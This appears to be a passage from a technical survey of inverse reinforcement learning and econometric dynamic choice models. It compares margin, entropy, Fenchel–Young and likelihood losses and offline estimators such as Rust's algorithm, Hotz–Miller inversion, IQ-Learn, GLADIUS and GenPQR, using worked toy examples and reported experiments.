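0.71(1 − g) + 0.29(1 + g) = 1 − 0.42g

which falls until g = 1 and rises after that. The margin has removed the collapse to zero, and the sign of g is right. But the minimum would also be at 1 if the commuter left 60 per cent of the time, or 99 per cent. The size of the estimate comes from the margin, which the analyst chose, and the loss throws away the information about preferences in the choice frequencies.

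Rawat and Rust report a related criticism by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who object that margin methods assume a single reward under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a set amount. This assumption can fail because real demonstrations are noisy and the features always leave out something the expert cared about.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell had already used a margin in 2000 to choose among the rewards that satisfy their inequalities. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, rewrote their method so that analysts can run it in standard software. For a reward that depends only on the state, and an expert who takes action a* in each state, the programme is

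minimise −Σₛ minₐ (E[V(s′) | s,a*] − E[V(s′) | s,a]) + λ Σₛ |r(s)|

where the inner minimum is over the actions other than a*. The first term rewards a large gap between the expert's action and the runner-up in each state. The second is a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. The reward must satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities, and no entry may exceed a bound r_max in size. V is linear in r, so the whole problem is convex, and one extra variable per state turns it into a linear programme.

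For the exactly optimal commuter, the gap between the two actions is r(Work) − r(Home) in both states. The objective is therefore

−2(r(Work) − r(Home)) + λ(|r(Work)| + |r(Home)|)

For any λ below 2, the solution is r_max at Work and −r_max at Home, which matches the true reward after shifting and rescaling. Above 2, the solution is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and give a formula for it. They recommend searching for a λ just below the threshold to get the simplest nonzero reward. This preference for simplicity is an assumption about the expert. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Ramachandran and Amir that Ng and Russell's method finds the reward that someone would consider most probable if they believed in advance that most states carry no reward.

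Zhu and colleagues tested the programme on a grid of 256 squares, where 10 per cent of moves went in a random direction, and solved it in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward implied the right action in 94 per cent of squares and had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward would score about 0. Because the programme is convex, any two analysts who run it on the same data also reach the same minimum value. Zhu and colleagues stress that this matters in neuroscience and psychology, where later experiments may depend on an inferred reward.

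The programme received the expert's complete policy, though, and its hard inequalities allow little inconsistency. If an animal heads for food in the morning and water in the afternoon, its choices may contradict each other, leaving only trivial solutions such as a zero reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the log into stretches with one goal each and fitting a reward to each stretch, but in their own test they already knew where to split. Another option is to allow violations of the inequalities but penalise them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a soft-margin version, which is still convex when the dynamics are known and the reward is a weighted sum of features.

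### The entropy surrogate

Instead of adding a margin, an analyst can add the softmax expert's entropy bonus to the best achievable total:

L(r) = max over policies π of {total reward of π under r + α × entropy of π} − total reward the expert collected under r

This is still a maximum of linear functions of r, because the entropy of a fixed policy doesn't depend on r. For the commuter's choice at Home, with α = 1, it becomes

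L(g) = log(1 + exp(g)) − 0.71g

The slope is exp(g)/(1 + exp(g)) − 0.71, the predicted share of departures minus the observed share. It is zero at g = 0.9, the true value.

In a longer problem, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as motorway kilometres and left turns for a driver. A small increase in the weight on left turns raises the best achievable total by that increase times the number of left turns the current policy makes. The policy also changes slightly, but this has no first-order effect because the policy was already the best one. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is therefore the amount of that feature the model predicts minus the average amount in the log. At the minimum, the softmax policy matches the expert's average for every feature, which is called feature matching.

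Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived the softmax policy from feature matching in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Many policies match the expert's feature totals, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the most entropy, which assumes the least beyond what the data require. Its feature weights are the Lagrange multipliers for the matching requirements. The entropy is "causal" because it counts only the randomness in the choices. Rawat and Rust explain that an earlier version from 2008 used the entropy of whole paths, including randomness from the environment, which made the model too likely to choose risky actions when outcomes were uncertain. The approach correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' paths held back for testing.

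To minimise the loss, the analyst repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes the feature totals that the resulting policy would produce, and raises the weights of features whose totals are lower than in the demonstrations. Each round requires solving a complete planning problem.

### One formula behind the surrogates

All these surrogates are Fenchel–Young losses, a family that Blondel and colleagues developed for prediction tasks such as classification and ranking. Let x be the expert's observed behaviour, written as a list of how often each state and action occurred. Write ⟨r,x⟩ for its total reward and Ω(x) for a penalty on behaviour. The Fenchel–Young loss is

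L(r; x) = max over x′ of {⟨r,x′⟩ − Ω(x′)} + Ω(x) − ⟨r,x⟩

The maximum is at least the value at x′ = x, so the loss is never negative. It is convex in r for the same reason as before, and its slope is always the predicted behaviour minus the observed behaviour. Sakaue and colleagues show that setting the penalty Ω to zero for every achievable behaviour gives the suboptimality loss. Setting Ω to minus α times the entropy gives the entropy surrogate, apart from a constant. Setting it to minus the required margin gives the margin loss, but Ω then differs for each demonstration. Setting it to half the sum of squared probabilities gives another loss.

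The table shows where each loss is smallest for the commuter's choice at Home, whose true g is 0.9, and for an expert who always goes.

| Loss | Commuter who goes 71% of the time | Expert who always goes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong predictions | any g above 0 | any g above 0 |
| Suboptimality | 0 | any g from 0 up |
| Margin of 1 | 1 | any g from 1 up |
| Squared penalty | 0.42 | any g from 1 up |
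| Entropy, α = 1 | 0.9 | no minimum; the loss keeps falling as g grows |

The squared penalty and the entropy surrogate both reproduce the 71 per cent exactly, but they imply different preferences because they correspond to different kinds of noise. The entropy surrogate recovers the right preferences here only because the commuter is a softmax expert. An analyst who chooses a surrogate is therefore partly assuming how experts make mistakes, even if the reason for the choice is computational convenience.

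The last row matters when an expert rarely departs from their usual action. If the log contains no such departures, the entropy surrogate pushes g towards infinity. The analyst then has to bound or penalise the reward, and that bound or penalty determines the reward's size.

### How the losses behave under noise

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true answer as the data grow. According to Li and colleagues, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq found that several established losses in inverse optimisation can fail this test when decisions are noisy. Their squared-distance loss passes it, but someone has to minimise it. Li and colleagues propose the Fenchel–Young loss as a substitute and prove a bound on the resulting error:

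decision error ≤ 2 × (smoothing error) + (4/α) × (excess surrogate loss)

The decision error is the average squared distance between the decisions that the estimated and true objectives imply. The smoothing error arises because the penalty moves the model's decisions away from the exact optimum. The excess surrogate loss is the amount by which the estimate's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss. A smaller α reduces the smoothing error but gives any remaining excess loss more weight in the bound. To derive a finite-sample guarantee from this bound, Li and colleagues also assume that the smoothed model can reproduce the average observed decision in every situation, which they concede could be a strong assumption.

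The losses were tested on simulated decisions with random noise added, and the results were averaged over 100 repetitions. In one problem, the decision-maker divides a limited budget among options whose costs are partly known. The table shows the error in the estimated parameters.

| Method | 50 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Fenchel–Young, squared penalty | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Suboptimality | 3.81 | 4.56 |
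| Violation of the optimality conditions | 4.25 | 4.96 |
| Smoothing the decisions first | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The suboptimality loss gave worse parameter estimates with more data, although the decisions those estimates implied were nearly as good as those from the Fenchel–Young loss. An analyst who checked only the decisions would not notice that the parameters were wrong.

In another problem, the best decision depended only on the sign of each parameter. The suboptimality loss gave perfect decisions because its estimates, though close to zero, had the right signs. The Fenchel–Young loss also gave perfect decisions, but its parameter error fell only from 2.76 to 2.19 as the sample grew from 50 to 1,000. No loss could have reduced this error much further, since the decisions contain almost no information about the parameters' sizes.

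Li and colleagues also estimated travel times from shortest routes between 45 districts of Los Angeles. With two years of data, routes based on the Fenchel–Young estimates were 0.84 per cent worse than the best possible, compared with 3.3 to 30.4 per cent for four alternatives. The calculation took 11 seconds, while the alternatives took 4 to 20 minutes.

### When the entropy surrogate matches maximum likelihood

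Statisticians would normally use maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Its loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. For the single choice at Home, this loss is exactly the entropy surrogate. Rawat and Rust present the two as equivalent in general. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that they are equivalent with unlimited data, but that with a finite log their equivalence depends on the dynamics.

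Consider a process with a fixed starting state s₁ and a fixed number of steps, without discounting. Adding up the log-probabilities of the expert's choices aₜ in states sₜ, as in the analysis of Wei and colleagues' method, gives

−α Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(s₁) − Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ])

The left-hand side is the likelihood loss times α. The first two terms on the right make up the entropy surrogate, which is the best achievable total, including the entropy bonus, minus what the expert collected. The last sum is the expert's luck, meaning how much better the expert's next states turned out than the average outcome of the same actions.

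The two losses agree on an unlimited log because luck averages zero over it. If every action has a certain outcome, luck is zero at every step, and the losses agree on any log. They also agree under random dynamics if the candidate rewards all have the form α log π(a|s), because the value of every state is then zero and so luck is too. Fitting such rewards is the same as behavioural cloning. For other rewards, the losses differ on a finite log with random outcomes. Zurcher's log, which Rust fitted by maximum likelihood, is an example because Zurcher couldn't control how far each bus was driven in a month.

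### A two-step example

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a small example to show that the likelihood loss need not be convex. The process has two states, x and y, two actions, a and b, and two steps, with α = 1. The expert starts in x. Action a always leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. The first step carries no reward. On the second step, a earns θₓ in state x and θ_y in state y, and b earns nothing. In the only logged run, the expert takes b, lands in y and takes a.

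The second-step values are V(x) = log(1 + exp(θₓ)) and V(y) = log(1 + exp(θ_y)). On the first step, a is worth V(y) and b is worth the average of V(x) and V(y), so a is ahead by half of V(y) − V(x). The likelihood loss adds up the two choices:

log(1 + exp(½(V(y) − V(x)))) + log(1 + exp(−θ_y))

The luck in this run is V(y) minus the average of the two values, which equals ½(V(y) − V(x)). Subtracting this luck term from the likelihood loss gives the entropy surrogate.

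| (θₓ, θ_y) | Likelihood loss | Luck | Entropy surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.946 | 0.346 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.643 | 1.368 | 0.275 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 1.054 | 0.426 |

On a line segment, a convex loss at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the two ends. The likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it isn't even quasiconvex, a weaker property that only requires the loss between two points to be no higher than the larger of their two values. This hump doesn't prove that a downhill search would get stuck, but it removes the guarantee that it won't. The entropy surrogate has no hump, and its value at the midpoint is lower than at either end.

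The entropy surrogate is convex, but it can favour a reward under which the expert's action is very unlikely, as more extreme rewards show. With θ = (20, 10), ending in x is much better than ending in y, which explains why the expert took b. The likelihood loss is 0.007 and the entropy surrogate is 5.007. With θ = (−10, 10), ending in y is much better, and the entropy surrogate is now the lower of the two. But an expert with that reward would almost certainly have taken a, which leads to y for certain. The surrogate is low only because the run happened to end in y and collected 10. On this log, minimising the two losses leads to opposite conclusions about which state the expert prefers.

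Over many runs, b leads to x about as often as to y, and the disagreement shrinks. With fewer runs, the chance outcomes of b add noise to the estimates from the entropy surrogate but not to those from the likelihood loss.

### What convexity leaves unsolved

A convex loss can have many minimizers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the entropy surrogate lacks curvature in exactly those directions of the reward that the expert's behaviour can't identify. With unlimited data, the loss is completely flat in those directions, so the reward a solver returns depends on its starting point or on any penalty the analyst has added. Getting the same reward again from the same starting point is therefore no evidence that it is right.

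When outcomes are random and the log is finite, the entropy surrogate can take different values for reward functions that imply the same behaviour. Suppose a fair coin toss sends the expert to x or y whatever they do, and 6 of the 10 recorded runs went to x. Adding c to every reward in x and subtracting c/2 from every reward before the toss is potential shaping, so it doesn't change behaviour. But it raises the average total in the log by 0.6c − 0.5c = 0.1c, while the best achievable total stays the same. The surrogate therefore falls by 0.1c, and a solver could lower it without limit by increasing c. The likelihood loss doesn't change, because the choice probabilities don't. An analyst who uses the entropy surrogate should first fix the unidentified directions, for example with anchor actions.

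The loss is also convex only in the reward itself, or in the weights of a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. With a neural network, it is no longer convex in the weights. For example, if the true reward is f(s) and the model is w₁w₂f(s), which is about the simplest two-layer network, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the true reward, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives zero reward, which fits worse. The loss therefore has two separate valleys. Larger networks have many more, so different training runs can end with different rewards. Bagnell and colleagues extended margin planning beyond a fixed set of features by boosting, which builds a complicated function from simple ones.

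Evaluating the surrogate requires the dynamics too, because they are needed to compute the best achievable total. An offline analyst has to estimate them from the log. The loss is convex for any fixed estimate, but errors in the estimate move its minimum. If all of the commuter's trips succeed but the analyst believes that only 80 per cent do, the same departures from Home imply that being at Work is worth 1.25 more than being at Home, instead of 1 more.

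Some special cases avoid this step. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) covers systems whose next state is linear in the current state and control, with quadratic costs. If the data are noise-free and informative enough, recorded trajectories can replace the model exactly, and the problem stays convex. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2025) applies the suboptimality loss to Q instead of the reward. Finding the best action under a given Q takes no planning, so computing the loss itself does not require the dynamics. The method also keeps part of Q above a minimum size, which rules out the zero solution. The resulting Q reproduces the expert's actions, but recovering a reward from it would still require subtracting the expected future value, which depends on the dynamics.

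### Can one method be both tractable and statistically optimal?

Under random dynamics, the entropy surrogate is easy to minimise but does not make full use of the data, while the likelihood loss is statistically better but may be hard to minimise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour left open whether any method can have both advantages, even in problems small enough to list every state.

Rawat and Rust describe an econometric method, published by Aguirregabiria and Mira in 2002, that partly solves this problem for large logs. It estimates the choice probabilities by counting, uses them to compute each state's value under any candidate reward, and then finds the reward that best explains the choices. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, these values are linear in the weights, so each fit is an ordinary convex problem. Errors in the initial counts have no first-order effect on the result,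 so the method is as accurate as maximum likelihood when the log is large enough. Repeating the procedure with updated probabilities leads to the maximum-likelihood estimate if it converges, but it may not converge.

van der Laan and colleagues also correct for first-stage errors, and reach the best possible large-sample accuracy for specific quantities, such as the value of a given policy, with flexible machine-learning estimates. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward, and proves that its estimates converge to the truth as the data grow. These are all large-sample results, and counting works only if the log contains enough visits to every state that matters. For a short log with random outcomes and rarely visited states, the question is still open.

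## Estimating the reward from a fixed log

A softmax expert's choice frequencies determine the differences between action values in each state. An anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows, then fixes their level through the soft Bellman equation. Estimating the differences is an ordinary classification problem. The equation is harder to use because it contains the expected value of the next state, while a log contains only the next states that occurred. Estimation methods differ mainly in how they handle this expectation. Those described here assume a softmax expert and a known discount factor, and we set α = 1 to fix the scale.

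### Solving the planning problem for every candidate reward

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm fits a reward r_θ with a few parameters θ, such as the cost of a replacement and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage. An inner loop takes one candidate θ and applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until Q stops changing. An outer loop computes how probable the resulting policy makes the recorded actions and adjusts θ to raise that probability:

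maximise over θ: Σ log π_θ(a|s), where π_θ is the softmax policy for r_θ

This is maximum likelihood, so it uses the data efficiently if the reward has the assumed form and the dynamics are right. The inner loop requires a lot of computation. Each round only multiplies the error in Q by γ, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 135 rounds when γ = 0.95 and about 69,000 when γ = 0.9999, the value Rust used for Zurcher. Policy iteration, which alternates between valuing a policy exactly and improving it, needs only a few rounds, but Rawat and Rust point out that the computation per round grows with the cube of the number of states.

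The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A grid with 20 levels per variable has 20 states if mileage is the only variable, but about 10 trillion with ten variables. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for continuous problems in general, no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

The inner loop also needs the dynamics. Su and Judd (2012) removed the nesting by treating the state values as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint on them, but their method still needs the dynamics. Zeng and colleagues (2023) scaled up the nested approach with neural networks and a dynamics model fitted to the log. Kang notes that this method still has an inner planning loop and inherits any errors in the fitted dynamics.

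### Hotz and Miller's inversion

In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to skip the inner loop. The analyst first estimates the choice probabilities and the dynamics, then treats both as known. The logarithms of the probabilities give the differences between action values, and the values themselves come from the linear equation in the anchor theorem:

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a₀]

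The analyst solves this equation once instead of solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. If there are too many states to solve it exactly, the analyst can simulate. Starting from s, the simulation takes the anchor action at every step, draws each next state from the estimated dynamics, and adds up the discounted values of r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s). For the commuter at Home, with staying as the anchor, each step contributes 1.24 before discounting and the total is 12.4. The simulation must take the anchor action even where the expert rarely would, because simulating with the expert's policy would solve a different equation.

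Some problems don't require the simulation. Replacing a bus engine, for example, resets its mileage, so every bus has the same future after a replacement. If replacement costs the same at every mileage, the difference between two engines' values depends only on log π(replace|s). An engine at a mileage where Zurcher replaces 1 per cent a month is worth log 7, or about 1.9, more to him than one at a mileage where he replaces 7 per cent, which is roughly $1,500 at the scale estimated earlier.

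The method is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the anchor's true probability is 1 per cent and the estimate is 0.5 per cent, −log π is too high by 0.69. The same error in every state would add 6.9 to each state's estimated value when γ = 0.9.

The dynamics are also hard to estimate when there are many state variables. Kang gives the error of a flexible estimate as roughly N^(−c/d), where N is the number of observations, d is the number of state variables and c depends on how smooth the dynamics are. If c = 1, halving the error takes twice as much data with one variable and 1,024 times as much with ten. Hotz and Miller's method therefore avoids exponential growth in computation, but the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

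### Learning from recorded next states

Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) avoid modelling the dynamics by using the recorded next states directly. They take the transitions in which the expert chose the anchor action and compute a target for each:

y = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γV(s′)

The correct V(s) equals y on average. The first method, a form of temporal-difference learning, moves V(s) slightly towards y after each transition. The second, approximate value iteration, computes all the targets y from the current V, fits a new V to them by regression, and repeats.

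One of Kang's examples shows that both methods can fail even when the model can represent the right answer. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, all rewards are zero, and γ = 0.99. The model has one parameter θ, with V(1) = θ and V(2) = 2θ, so θ = 0 gives the correct values. Suppose that 99 per cent of the log comes from state 1 and θ starts at 1. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises θ. This raises V(2) twice as much as V(1), which moves the target further away. Updates from state 2 lower θ, but they are too rare and too small to stop it growing without limit. Approximate value iteration also diverges, because each regression multiplies θ by about 1.94.

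In a linear model, the updates would converge if the log visited states in the same proportions as someone who always took the anchor action. But the log comes from an expert who takes a mix of all the actions, so the proportions usually differ. Deep reinforcement learning programs often stabilise their updates with a target network, a copy of the model that is held fixed for a while. Kang proves that using a full version of the target network turns the first method into the second, so it doesn't remove the problem.

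### The double-sampling problem

An alternative is to put both sides of the Bellman equation into a single loss and minimise it directly. The obvious choice is the squared gap between them, with the recorded next state in place of the expectation:

(r(s,a) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²

Let γ = 0.9, and suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The correct Q is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The recorded next state gives a target of either 0 or 9, so the correct Q is always off by 4.5 and its average squared error is 20.25. This equals γ² times the variance of the next state's value, or 0.81 × 25.

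Now consider a wrong candidate that values the two next states at 4 and 6 and sets Q to 7.5, which is 3 above what its own values imply. Its targets are 3.6 and 5.4, and its average loss is 9.81. The loss therefore prefers this candidate to the correct answer because its next-state values vary less. In general,

average squared gap = (true gap)² + γ² × variance of V(s′)

The second term depends on the candidate and doesn't shrink as the log grows. Two independent next states from the same state and action would solve this, because the product of their two gaps averages to the square of the true gap. Researchers therefore call it the double-sampling problem. When there are few states, the log contains repeated visits that could supply these samples, but when states are continuous, each one usually occurs only once.

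The solution is to estimate the variance and subtract it. The variance of V(s′) is the smallest average of (V(s′) − z)² over all numbers z. The best z is the mean of V(s′), which is 5 for both candidates in the example. Subtracting 0.81 × 25 from the correct candidate's loss leaves 0, and subtracting 0.81 × 1 from the wrong candidate's loss leaves 9, the square of its true gap, so the correct candidate now has the lower loss.

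When there are many states, the analyst replaces z with a function ζ(s,a), fitted by regressing V(s′) on the state and action. This gives a minimax problem in which the analyst chooses Q to minimise the corrected loss and ζ to maximise it by making the subtracted term as small as possible.

The correction is accurate only if ζ is. If ζ predicted 3 instead of 5 in the example, the method would subtract 0.81 × 29 = 23.49, and the correct Q would have a loss of −3.24. Training could then lower the loss by choosing a Q whose next-state values are hard for ζ to predict. If ζ is so flexible that it memorises the recorded next state for each state and action, the subtracted term is zero and the original bias returns.

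Values can be inaccurate even when the true gap is small. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to every value changes the gap by only (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.9999, values that are all 1,000 too high leave a gap of 0.1. This shift doesn't affect choices and changes the recovered reward by only 0.1, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how well off the expert is.

### IQ-Learn

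IQ-Learn, short for inverse soft-Q learning, avoids planning by searching over Q instead of r. Garg and colleagues introduced it in 2021. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives a reward that any candidate Q solves exactly:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V_Q(s′) | s,a]

In the simplest version, the method chooses Q to maximise

average of r_Q − (1 − γ) × average starting value V_Q(s₀) − λ × average of r_Q²/4

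where the averages of r_Q and r_Q² are over the expert's discounted visits. Kang shows that the first two terms add up to the average of log π_Q(a|s), the log-probability of the expert's actions, because successive state values cancel along each path. These terms therefore fit the choices exactly as behavioural cloning does, and adding any function of the state to Q leaves them unchanged. Only the last term, a penalty on large rewards, selects one reward from all those that fit.

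The penalty has no reason to select the expert's reward. Suppose the log covers Home and Work in the proportions in which the commuter visits them, and λ is too small to disturb the fit. IQ-Learn then gives these rewards:

| State and action | True reward | IQ-Learn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | −0.67 |
| Home, go | 0 | −0.17 |
| Work, stay | 1 | 0.27 |
| Work, go | 1 | −0.22 |

The second column reproduces the commuter's choices perfectly. But if someone locks the door at Home, it predicts that the commuter will try the door 62 per cent of the time instead of the correct 50 per cent. The penalty also squares an expression that contains the expected next value, so an analyst who substitutes the recorded next state faces the double-sampling problem again.

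### Adding a corrected Bellman term at the anchor

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, combine the likelihood with the corrected Bellman loss. They minimise over Q the average over the log of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] × {(r(s,a₀) + γV_Q(s′) − Q(s,a₀))² − γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a₀))²}

The factor 1[a = a₀] is 1 when the expert took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The likelihood term fits the differences between the actions' values, and the Bellman term fixes the level of those values in each state. The Bellman term applies only to the anchor because that is the only action whose reward the analyst knows.

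The GLADIUS algorithm alternates between two small steps. One moves ζ(s,a) towards V_Q(s′) for recorded transitions of every action, and the other adjusts Q to lower the loss. At the end, the reward estimate is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). The analyst doesn't need the full distribution of next states, because the formula uses only the average of V_Q(s′), which ζ estimates.

The loss isn't convex, so Kang and colleagues rely on a weaker property, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the squared slope to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum, so the search can stop only at a minimum. They prove that this holds in a region around the starting point if the model is flexible enough to adjust its outputs independently at all the logged points, as sufficiently wide neural networks can. If the model can also represent the correct Q, the error from limited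 data shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The error from stopping after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. But this flexibility also lets ζ memorise next states when each state occurs only once, so the correction may not work even if the search reaches the minimum.

#### Tests on simulated buses

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simplified version of Zurcher's problem. Mileage has 20 levels and rises by one to four levels each period. The maintenance cost equals the mileage level, the replacement cost is 5, and γ = 0.95. Each simulated bus runs for 100 periods. The table shows the average percentage error in the reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action. They gave Rust's algorithm the true dynamics and the fact that maintenance costs are linear in mileage. SAmQ, by Geng and colleagues, groups similar states to reduce the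 computation needed for planning.

| Buses | Rust's algorithm | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | ran out of memory | 119 | 46 |

More data didn't help IQ-Learn, as one would expect of a method that doesn't identify the reward. Kang and colleagues say it makes errors because it doesn't enforce the Bellman equation. But r_Q satisfies that equation by definition, so the missing anchor is a better explanation.

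Surprisingly, a neural network did better than maximum likelihood with the correct form of reward. Kang and colleagues point out that the expert rarely lets mileage rise, so the score depends mostly on low mileages. In one test with 1,000 buses, the evaluation data contained 7,994 maintenance decisions at mileage 1, one at mileage 8 and none at 9 or 10. At mileage 10, where the true reward is −10, Rust's algorithm was closer, with an estimate of −10.12 compared with −9.36 for GLADIUS. GLADIUS also takes the anchor's true reward as given, while Rust's algorithm estimates both costs. Replacement has a certain outcome in this version of the problem, so if it is the anchor, there is no double-sampling bias to correct.

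A harder version of the experiment used 1,000 buses and added random variables, each with about 20 values, that affected neither the reward nor the mileage. GLADIUS had an error of 1.24 per cent with 2 added variables, 6.07 per cent with 20 and 11.35 per cent with 100. With 100 added variables there are about 10¹³⁰ possible states, and IQ-Learn's error was 321 per cent and behavioural cloning's was 289 per cent. SAmQ came close to GLADIUS with 2 and 5 added variables, but has no results for 20 or more. The experiment shows that GLADIUS can learn to ignore irrelevant variables, which is easier than handling 100 variables that all matter.

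Kang and colleagues also predicted that behavioural cloning would copy the expert better, because it doesn't have to satisfy the Bellman equation, but the results were mixed. In Lunar Lander, GLADIUS reached 107 per cent of the expert's average score from a single demonstration, compared with 103 per cent for cloning. With seven demonstrations, cloning led by 106 to 101 per cent. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, which was 10 percentage points or more. In Cartpole, where the player balances a pole, both methods matched the expert with one or three demonstrations. Accurate imitation is therefore weak evidence of which method recovers the reward better.

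### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces GenPQR, which separates the two parts of the problem. Classification had been used before. Arora and Doshi describe a method by Klein and colleagues that trains a classifier to predict the expert's action. The classifier scores each action using the features it is expected to lead to, and the weights on those features define both Q and the reward. Unlike that method, GenPQR doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

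It starts from the fact that log π(a|s) is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. The task is then to find the potential shaping that turns it into the reward with the required normalisation. Let μ be a reference policy and g(s) the known average reward under μ in each state. An ordinary anchor is the special case in which μ always takes a₀. GenPQR solves

q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_b μ(b|s′) q(s′,b) | s,a]

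and then computes

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) q(s,b) + g(s)

Here q is the value of taking action a and then following μ forever, if the reward at each step were log π − g. With the correct anchors, the commuter's q is −12.4 for both actions at Home and −13.4 for both at Work. Since q equals its average under μ in both states, the recovered rewards equal g, which is 0 at Home and 1 at Work.

To run the method on a log, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions and takes the logarithm of its probabilities. Starting with q = 0, the analyst computes the right-hand side of the first equation for each recorded transition, using the recorded next state and the previous round's q. Regressing these numbers on the state and action gives the next q. The random next states add noise to the targets, but they don't bias the regression, because the previous q stays fixed and the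 function being fitted therefore can't reduce that noise.

This procedure resembles approximate value iteration, so it needs similar safeguards. The paper's error bound requires a log that covers the states and actions μ would visit, and a model that can approximate each round's targets. Kang's two-state example violates the second requirement. Its targets are the same in both states, but its model always makes one state's value twice the other's. The bound also grows when the expert rarely takes some actions. If the smallest choice probability is 1 per cent, the classification-error term is multiplied by 10.

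The paper compares GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, which learns values only from transitions where the expert took the anchor action. GenPQR can use all the transitions. Both methods started from the same estimate of the expert's policy, and the results are averages over 100 simulations.

| Log | Anchor transitions | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
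| 200 runs, rare anchor | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 runs, rare anchor | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 runs, common anchor | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when the anchor is rare. With 2,500 runs and 40 actions, the anchor appeared only about 800 times, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. But even in the last row of the table, the rewards from both methods had a correlation of only 0.73 with the true ones. The simulated transitions were deterministic, so these results don't show how well the regressions work when outcomes are random.

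Another experiment replaced the assumed anchor with measurements. One data set recorded the expert's actions but no rewards, and a second recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. The average reward in each state, taken from the second set, can serve as g, with the expert's own policy as μ. With 20 actions and 5,000 runs in the second set, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a correct anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. With only 100 runs in the second set, measuring g was no better than using the anchor. A hospital with outcome records but no treatment records could use this approach, provided its doctors choose treatments the same way as those in the main log and the outcomes measure what the doctors care about.

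### Confidence intervals

A recovered reward is more useful if the analyst knows how much it would change with another log of the same size. Rust's algorithm gives standard errors, but they can mislead if the reward doesn't have the assumed form. Flexible methods don't assume a form, but they smooth the data to reduce noise, which often biases their estimates. As the log grows, this bias can shrink more slowly than the sampling error, leaving an ordinary confidence interval centred in the wrong place.

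Van der Laan and colleagues solve this problem for specific quantities, such as the difference in value between two treatment policies. The analyst first estimates the choice probabilities and values with any suitable machine-learning method and calculates the quantity from them. The analyst then uses the recorded data to compute a correction that removes the main effect of errors in those estimates. The correction has one part for the choice probabilities and another for the dynamics. For the dynamics part, the analyst can reuse formulas that statisticians have derived for data with observed rewards.

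After the correction, the remaining bias depends on products of the first-stage errors. If two estimates are each off by about 0.05, their product is only 0.0025. With 10,000 independent runs, the sampling error is on the order of 0.01, so the bias no longer matters much. The corrected estimate is an average of one number per run, and a 95 per cent interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of those numbers)/√n

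The method covers the values of given policies, values after the expert loses some options, and summary coefficients of a normalised reward. It doesn't provide a band around the whole reward function. The theory assumes many independent runs of the same length, so it suits records from a fleet of buses better than one person's diary. It also requires every action to have a probability safely above zero.

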